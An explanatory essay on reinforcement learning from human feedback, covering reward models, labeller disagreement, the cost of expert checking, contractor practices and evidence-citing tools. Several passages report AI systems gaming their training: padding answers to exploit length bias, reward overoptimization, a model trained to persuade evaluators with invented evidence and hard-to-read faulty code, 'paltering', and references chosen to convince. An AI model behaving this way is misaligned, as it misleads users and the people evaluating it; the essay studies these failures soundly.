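# Human labelling for open-ended chatbots: its limits on varied and factual questions, and the proposed supplements

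## How human judgements train a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model, a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time. Its makers have trained it further to answer questions and carry out requests. Much of this further training relies on human judgement. Companies pay people, called labellers, to write good answers and to compare answers the model has produced, then adjust the model to produce more of what the labellers favoured. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and is now one of several stages in making a chatbot.

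Chatbots need this training because pretraining, the first stage, teaches a language model to predict the next word of text taken mostly from the web. A pretrained model tends to continue a text instead of replying to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

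Most people can read two letters of condolence and pick the better one, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. RLHF turns these choices into a score that a training program can increase.

### Example answers, then comparisons

The standard historical case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text. Of the 19 labellers who later filled in a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino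 and Bangladeshi (22 per cent each) and American (17 per cent).

A prompt is the text that a user submits. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model in the Playground, an OpenAI web page. OpenAI repeatedly notified these customers that it might train on what they typed. The labellers had to write the first prompts themselves, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. More than 96 per cent of the prompts were in English.

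In the first step, the labellers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. This "supervised fine-tuning" teaches the model to reply to prompts. It is limited because each example shows one acceptable answer but not how much worse other answers would have been.

For the second step, OpenAI gathered about 33,000 prompts, had its models write several answers to each, and asked labellers to rank between four and nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair gives a preference label recording which answer ranked higher. Ranking also means the labeller does not have to decide whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7. In *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback for text generation, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues describe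 reducing an answer to a single score as a hard and ill-defined task for people, and rankings as generally easier to collect.

The ranking depends on the labellers' instructions. When collecting training data, OpenAI told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. When evaluating the finished models, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

### From comparisons to a score

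The preference labels then go into a second model, the reward model. InstructGPT's was a smaller relative of GPT-3 with its last layer replaced, so that it took in a prompt and an answer and put out a single number. To fit that number to the labels, OpenAI used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

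P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller shown both answers will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, and the scale has no natural zero. OpenAI set the zero by shifting all the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

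The training program fits the reward model by penalising bad predictions. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the labeller chose A and about 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The program then adjusts the reward model's parameters slightly to lower the total penalty over tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. Because the formula uses probabilities, it can accommodate labellers who disagree with one another. It has no term for whether answer A was true, so a false statement that labellers consistently like will get a high score.

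### Training against the score

The third step does not involve the labellers. The chatbot receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. InstructGPT's training repeated this cycle 256,000 times on about 31,000 customer prompts.

Left alone, the cycle would push the score up by any available route, including strange text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step. The amount the program maximised for each answer was, leaving aside an extra term that preserved general language skills,

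reward − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start)

with β set at 0.02. An answer that is as likely as it was at the start costs nothing. One that training has made a thousand times likelier costs 0.02 × 6.9, or about 0.14 points of reward. Averaged over the chatbot's answers, the logarithm is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, and so the usual name for this term is the KL penalty.

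Judged by the labellers' preferences, the method worked very well. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and when the models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, favoured it at about the same rate. On tasks where the answer should use only text supplied by the user, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

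### How far a limited set of labels can stretch

A reward model is useful because it can keep scoring answers after the labelling budget has run out. Forty people could not have read 256,000 answers at the pace of a training run, and each new version of the chatbot writes answers that no labeller has seen. The reward model scores them all by extending whatever pattern it found in the labelled pairs. This is justified only if the new questions and answers resemble the labelled ones and the labels were right.

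InstructGPT's mistakes illustrate both conditions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, meaning that the training prompts did not resemble this question closely enough. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately and listed factors that might matter. The researchers suspected that the labels were at fault here. They had instructed labellers to reward humility about what one knows, but the labellers may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

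Resemblance is the harder condition to maintain, because the labels describe answers from an early version of the chatbot and the third step changes those answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a shift between two distributions. The optimised chatbot may produce lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparison data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Unfamiliar questions can cause a similar problem. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a family of reasoning models, Nvidia's engineers trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. They found that prompts unlike those pairs often made the reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse, so they trained the chatbot only on prompts from the reward model's training data. That keeps the scores reliable but narrows the range of questions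 used in that stage.

A reward model with this weakness can still look sound. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) finds that strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones can do well on data like their training data yet fail to generalise to other preference datasets. The direct remedy is to label answers closer to those the current chatbot writes, which the mathematical analysis in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports. OpenAI did some of this for InstructGPT, though most of its comparisons used answers from earlier, supervised models.

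Collecting more labels of the same kind helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the best improvement each could support. The gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises that square root by about 40 per cent. The labels came from a large reward model instead of people, and the tests mostly selected the best of many ready-made answers instead of retraining a chatbot, so the exact curve may differ in practice. The paper's theory also implies that the distance a chatbot can safely drift from its starting model grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

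### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Length is the simplest example. Suppose labellers slightly prefer longer answers, perhaps because the longer ones in their sample were also more thorough. The reward model then learns to score longer answers higher. In the third step, the chatbot raises its score by padding its answers, which grow longer without telling the reader more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploitation of style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

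*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this process under controlled conditions, using one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judges and training proxy reward models on its labels. As a chatbot optimised against a proxy moved further from its starting point, its scores from both models rose at first. Past a certain distance, the gold-standard score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

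The KL penalty is standard, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In those same experiments, it gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, which suggests that it limits the drift without making it any safer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, says that some runs degenerated into repetition because the penalty was too weak and the rewards favoured surface features. Yet *Nemotron-Cascade* used no KL penalty, and its answers became less wordy and repetitive during RLHF. Its reward model was unusually large, and Nvidia's engineers had found that larger reward models were less affected by style. They had also capped the length of answers and kept to familiar prompts. The quality of the reward model's scores seems to matter at least as much as the penalty.

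### Questions with an answer key and questions without

Developers can train a chatbot on some tasks without a reward model. If the prompt is a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can check the chatbot's final answer against it. If the prompt asks for code, the program can run the code against tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that Lambert and his colleagues coined in 2024 in their work on Tülu 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model, and it has since driven much of the progress in reasoning. Developers now commonly train the same chatbot on both verifiable rewards and scores from a reward model.

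Where a checker exists, it tends to beat a reward model. Nvidia's engineers removed mathematics and competitive programming from the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade* for this reason. In early runs that included mathematics, performance on a test of competition problems fell by 2 per cent. But a checker can miss other qualities. When the same team rewarded the model for obeying explicit instructions, a poorly written summary could earn full marks by staying under 300 words. RLHF, in contrast, improved the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a benchmark of open-ended requests from 71.7 to 89.9, but lowered its score on a test of literal compliance with instructions from 66.3 to 45.5. The team attributes the drop partly to the fact that the qualities people like can conflict with strict constraints.

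Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. In InstructGPT's data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of prompts, while classification and question answering, the tasks best suited to automatic scoring, made up about 18 per cent. Even when a question has a settled answer, such as who built the Statue of Liberty, users don't supply it. A page of advice on a tenancy dispute may contain some sentences that are matters of taste and others that are true or false, but the reward model gives the whole page one score.

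Human labels for an open-ended chatbot must therefore cover enough kinds of questions and answers that the reward model seldom has to score an unfamiliar kind. When answers make factual claims, labellers must also prefer the correct answer over one that merely reads well, because the reward model has no other way to learn the difference.

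## Why labellers run short on range and on truth

Researchers disagree about what should supplement paid labellers. Some favour specialists with better tools, some favour AI judges (language models that rate answers in place of people), some would check factual claims automatically, and others would learn from ordinary users' reactions. All four proposals are motivated by the same three problems. People ask chatbots about too many things for labellers to cover, labellers disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices, and a false answer can be hard to spot in the time they have.

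### The size of the job

An illustrative calculation, with invented round numbers, gives a sense of scale. Suppose a developer sorts users' questions into 200 subjects, 10 types of task (explaining, summarising, drafting and so on) and 20 languages. That makes 40,000 kinds of question. The developer wants 50 comparisons of each kind, and three labellers for each comparison so that one careless reading does not decide the result:

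40,000 × 50 × 3 = 6 million ratings

If a labeller needs 10 minutes to read the prompt and both answers and choose between them, the ratings take 1 million hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is a year's work for 500 people.

In ten minutes a labeller can read two answers but can't research their claims. Suppose each answer contains 20 factual claims and each claim takes 15 minutes to check. One rating would then take 2 × 20 × 15 = 600 minutes, sixty times as long, and the project would take 60 million hours, or 30,000 people working for a year. The chatbot's answers would have changed by the time they finished.

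Real collections of preference labels are far smaller. InstructGPT had 33,000 comparison prompts, which is less than one for each of the 40,000 kinds. The 82,000 pairs used to train Nvidia's reward model would provide about two for each. If 96 per cent of InstructGPT's comparison prompts were in English, as its prompts were overall, only about 1,300 were in all other languages combined.

The calculation overstates the problem in some ways. A reward model can apply some of what it learns from one kind of question to another, a poem may contain no claims to check, and three labellers could share one person's research. But even a tenth of 60 million hours is more than most developers could obtain, and 200 subjects is a crude division of what people ask. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of preference data, quotes prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which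 people rated chatbots' replies. One person typed "Hello", another asked whether Kanye is a good role model, and a third said that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person. Although none of these prompts is technical, they call for quite different judgements.

### How often labellers agree

Early work on human feedback paid little attention to whether people agree in their judgements. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that almost all the recent ones relied on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Papers that aimed for "high-quality" text seldom discussed whether people agree on what that is.

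Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 76 per cent of the time and Anthropic's 63 per cent. OpenAI chose its labellers partly because they agreed with its researchers, which would tend to raise its figure. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, instead describes the 63 per cent as agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its labellers. When Wu asked 50 new people to judge pairs from Anthropic's dataset, their choices matched the existing labels 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

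Experts do better, but by less than one might hope. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Agreement can fall further when the subject is emotional. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, three people comparing conversations agreed 57.6 per cent of the time on average. One pair of them agreed only 49.1 per cent of the time, and with so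 few people, a single pair affects the average a good deal.

Some disagreement is tolerable, because voting corrects independent mistakes. Suppose one of two reports really is better and each expert has the same chance p of picking it. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714

which gives p ≈ 0.83. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92 per cent of the time. But this assumes that there is a better report to find and that the experts' mistakes have nothing to do with each other. On matters of taste, a vote finds only the more common taste. And if a persuasive falsehood fools one labeller, it will probably fool the next.

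Labellers also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that 10 people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time, and only 58.6 per cent when they had first called it "slightly better". The paper then tests its models only on the stronger preferences. This makes the test cleaner, but a developer who filtered training data the same way would lose the close cases, where the reward model most needs guidance.

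Asking labellers to explain their choices does not reliably expose the weak ones. In Wu's experiment, people chose the better of two answers and then justified the choice on a new page. On one trial in five, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the rival answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Because the page gave no side-by-side view, the result does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, but it does show that a fluent justification is poor evidence that the labeller had a reason when choosing.

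### What unstable labels do to the totals

Ghafouri and colleagues use the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets to argue that random inconsistency in people's ratings doesn't cancel out. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. One of them gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's ratings of two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points.

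The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters therefore changed the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Age, politics and other personal traits predicted very little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not simply screen for it when hiring.

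Filtering does not necessarily make the verdicts better. A rater who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent, while one who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. This alone could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues show that the choice of whose ratings to keep can determine nearly one verdict in five, but they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

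A developer might not notice the damage. Wu trained two reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after reversing some of the labels. With 10 per cent reversed, accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few quality checks would catch. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers is a more sensitive measure. It halved at 16 per cent wrong labels for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger. Reversing the closest 30 per cent of comparisons nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact. This matters because people most often change their minds about close comparisons. When Wu reversed half the labels, which left no information in them, the smaller reward model tended to score answers by their length.

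### What a label is supposed to represent

Whether disagreement is a fault depends on the labeller's job. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possibilities:

- **Extension.** Labellers apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the designers disagree with a label, they can overrule it.
- **Evidence.** Labellers know something the designers may not, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Their judgement gives the designers a reason to change their minds.
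- **Authority.** Labellers represent the public, and their decision counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's does.

InstructGPT mostly followed the extension model. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the language model to their own preferences, and they answered labellers' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's early RLHF work came closer to the evidence model because it let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit.

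Coyne argues that different questions need different models. Extension suits the question of whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because a company may decide that for itself. Authority is better suited to whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. For an answer about the dose of a medicine, Coyne recommends evidence, because the correct dose does not depend on what anybody prefers. Under extension, a pharmacist who knew that the designers had the dose wrong would have to repeat their mistake, and even a perfectly representative panel could vote for a dangerous dose under authority. Only the evidence model gives the developer a reason to trust the pharmacist, or anyone who has looked the dose up, over the other labellers.

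Many projects mix these roles. InstructGPT's instructions asked labellers to ensure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard to use. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain low agreement, which is plausible but untested. The proposed remedy is to collect separate labels for separate qualities, with different people and instructions for each. That would stop a pleasant tone from making up for a wrong dose. But it would multiply the number of labels needed, and projects would still have to find labellers who know the answers, though even specialists make mistakes.

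Under the evidence model, majority voting improves on individual judgement only when each labeller is more likely to be right than wrong. If an error is so well disguised that each labeller has only a 40 per cent chance of catching it, a majority of three independent labellers will catch it about 35 per cent of the time, and adding more labellers lowers that rate further.

### Errors that read well

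Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how well crowdworkers notice such errors. One group marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, while another scored the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

The crowdworkers' error marks were unreliable. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the same answers. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

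| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Answer assertively | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers judged the assertive answers wrong most often, yet crowdworkers found the fewest errors in them. The cautious answers were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their low error rate but not why crowdworkers marked them down. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023, but the gap between their error counts and the crowdworkers' is too large to dismiss easily.

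The crowdworkers had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. This implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time to look anything up.

If labellers reward confident errors, training might teach a chatbot to make them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the main task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They also trained a second model to write programs, rewarding it when its programs passed two simple tests. They then paid 35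 freelancers to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

Training made evaluators more likely to approve the model's output but barely made that output more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the first reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the second. For programs, the share rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the students wrote.

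An attempt to reproduce the training result failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025) that the original code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models did not see the passages at all. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, training with the Chatbot Arena reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only this one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' reactions has had this effect in deployed systems.

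In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, members of the original team defended the set-up as realistic. They wrote that many developers shorten long texts to save computing power and that real evaluators have no time to check long sources. The second point has some merit, since a labeller judging an answer about an obscure event is often in the same position as that reward model. But the original paper presented its method as standard RLHF, and a chatbot that cannot see the passage it must answer from is not a standard case. The training result is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, though it is good evidence about what happens when nobody can check the answer.

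*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 per cent of a model's answers the top rating. In a marketplace scenario, the model also produced more unverified claims, more empty rhetoric and more "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead.

The dispute over training has little bearing on one finding by Wen and colleagues. Before any RLHF, their freelancers misjudged more than 40 per cent of the answers about the passages, although they had only two options and a correct judgement doubled their pay. They could see the full passage but had only three minutes. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

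## The case for better-chosen and better-equipped people

Most of the people who missed errors in those experiments spent about three minutes on each judgement. Their results are good evidence about cheap, hurried labelling, but much weaker evidence about what a knowledgeable person could do with an afternoon and a decent search tool.

Defenders of human labelling can add that the alternatives depend on it. Developers test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with others, which normally come from people. If those people were wrong, an AI judge that repeats their mistakes will pass the test. People also know things that a language model may have had no chance to learn, such as which symptom a nurse would ask about first. And when a developer wants to know whether readers find an answer tactful, readers' opinions are what the developer is trying to measure. On this view, the remedy for bad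 labels is to hire people who know the subject and give them the time and equipment to check.

### Specialists and what they cost

Specialists catch faults that cheaper checks miss. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests reward models that handle pictures as well as text. For one part of the test, the researchers collected model answers that reached the correct option on college-exam questions in 30 subjects. Subject experts then read the reasoning behind those answers, and the researchers discarded 40 per cent of the samples because the reasoning was flawed, although an answer key would have marked them all correct.

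AI companies have moved in the same direction. According to the 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), the industry had begun to worry that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings sounded clever but were still unreliable. Developers began paying professionals to write model answers and, increasingly, the criteria for judging them. Mercor, a company that recruits these professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. Briefly's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, a digest of press reporting, puts the workforce of one OpenAI project, Stagecraft, at 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, who wrote material about their own occupations for at least $50 an hour.

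That rate is typical. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, reports a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026. Specialists can cost far more. Yasunaga and colleagues offered theirs $250 an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters advertising $400 for civil rights attorneys. But work labelled "expert" doesn't always pay that well. In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24.

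Having experts check every claim would be prohibitively expensive. In the earlier illustration, a labeller who researched every claim in two long answers needed 10 hours for one rating. That rating costs $500 at $50 an hour and $2,500 at $250 an hour, so six million ratings would cost between $3 billion and $15 billion. A developer can afford specialists for only some questions and has to decide which.

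Hiring qualified people also achieves little if the work wastes their qualifications. 凤凰网 follows a copywriter, under the pseudonym Katya, whose first Mercor project allowed several hours for each task. The company suspended it two days after she started and then cancelled it. Her next job was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. It began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, by the sociologist Casilli, reproduces a Guardian interview with a rater of Google's models. She had 30 minutes per task at first, and later 15, to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words. Fifteen minutes is better than three, but still short for an answer with 20 claims.

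### Project Lily

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a September report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) uses leaked documents to describe how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies for OpenAI. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of ChatGPT's answers. According to the instructions, replies should be accurate, helpful, clear, natural and "appropriately warm". OpenAI also uses the project to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) and to stop it from presenting itself as human.

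Two features of this design address problems from the previous section. Real prompts give OpenAI a sample of what people ask, including vague and rambling requests that labellers would be unlikely to invent. The summary may also help because, unlike the after-the-fact explanations in Wu's experiment, it can't be a rationalisation of the rating, and a second person can compare it with the prompt. The contractor still can't learn from either feature whether an answer is true.

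The context that helps a contractor judge whether advice suits a person may also identify that person, so some risk to privacy is unavoidable. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and in some of the prompts that Cox saw, users asked the chatbot not to share what they had written. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's previous requests, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI says that it first runs conversations through Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details, and acknowledges that the filter can miss some of them.

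Constantin (2026) argues in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI also had a legal duty to tell its European users about the practice. The European Union's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told them, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, for users who switch the setting on.

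### Labels that only look human

A week later, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that some contractors had been using chatbots to do their work. Two contractors on OpenAI projects said that people had been dismissed for this. Some of those projects involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor admitted using chatbots and supplied what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, says it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

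People who review contractors' work can only guess who is using a chatbot to do it. One document forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work. These signs might expose a pasted critique, but they are little help with a rating that has no written explanation, since a 6 out of 7 looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it.

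Secret AI use does a particular kind of damage, which a small calculation can show. Suppose three labellers judge the same pair independently and each has an 83 per cent chance of being right, as in the earlier estimate for experts judging research reports. Their majority is right about 92 per cent of the time, and any two of them agree about 72 per cent of the time. Now suppose two of the three paste in the verdict of one chatbot, which is also right 83 per cent of the time. Their votes always match and so always win, and the majority's accuracy drops to 83 per cent. Average agreement between pairs of labellers, meanwhile, rises:

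(1 + 0.72 + 0.72)/3 ≈ 0.81

The labels have got worse while the usual measure of their quality has improved. The developer has also paid for three opinions and received only one, from a model it could have queried directly for far less. If it later uses these labels to test an AI judge, the judge will look better than it is, because the test partly compares one model's labels with another's.

Paid labels can also go wrong without AI use. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either rated answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A modest number of such labels would barely change a reward model's measured accuracy, as Wu found with reversed labels.

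The bans meant to keep labels human also take tools away from labellers. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects may not even use Grammarly or AI translation. The alternative is to give labellers AI help openly and record what it contributed, which researchers have been trying since 2021.

### Quoted evidence and written critiques

Researchers first tried to spare labellers the work of looking up facts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, collect passages and write an answer that cited them. Labellers could then judge whether the passages supported the answer, which is easier than judging whether the answer is true. The researchers collected about 21,500 comparisons, 98 per cent of them on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labellers preferred the best model's answers to those written by people using the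 same browser 56 per cent of the time. With the references removed, new labellers preferred the model's answers to Reddit's highest-voted answers 69 per cent of the time.

DeepMind narrowed the labeller's task further. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that had to back its answer with a passage copied word for word from a web page. The software could block any quotation that did not match the source. Raters recorded separately whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to establish it. Only raters who matched the researchers' own preferences on 85 per cent of a test set could supply training data. GopherCite's answers met both standards for 80 per cent of factual questions and 67 per cent of questions that called for an explanation. When it declined the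 third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, those figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent. Later in 2022, DeepMind applied the same idea to conversation in Sparrow, a chatbot that showed evidence from web searches alongside its factual replies.

References help labellers check the evidence a model presents, but help little with evidence it has left out. Both teams saw that a genuine quotation can still mislead. Menick and colleagues concluded from a test built around common misconceptions that a supported claim is not always true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training encouraged the model to pick whichever references labellers would find convincing. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, WebGPT answered, with a source, that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also could not test whether WebGPT invented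 fewer facts than GPT-3, because labellers found subtle inventions hard to spot.

OpenAI's next tool, CriticGPT, gave labellers objections to an answer instead of support for it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors then compared several AI-written critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell a critique that found it from one that merely sounded thorough. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on these comparisons.

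On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, so haste can't fully explain the result. McAleese and colleagues attribute it mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that labellers had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code.

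People still improved the result. Contractors working from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors alone, and included fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. They often kept or deleted the AI's comments, and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the AI critics did alone, so the person helped mainly by removing false alarms.

### DeepFact: specialists alone and as auditors

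*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, March 2026) tested specialists on "deep research" reports, the long surveys that AI agents write after searching the literature. The experts were PhD students who had published as first author in the field they were checking, in areas such as public health and control theory. Each wrote six research questions, received AI-written reports on them, and chose the three they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which at three per expert implies only five experts.

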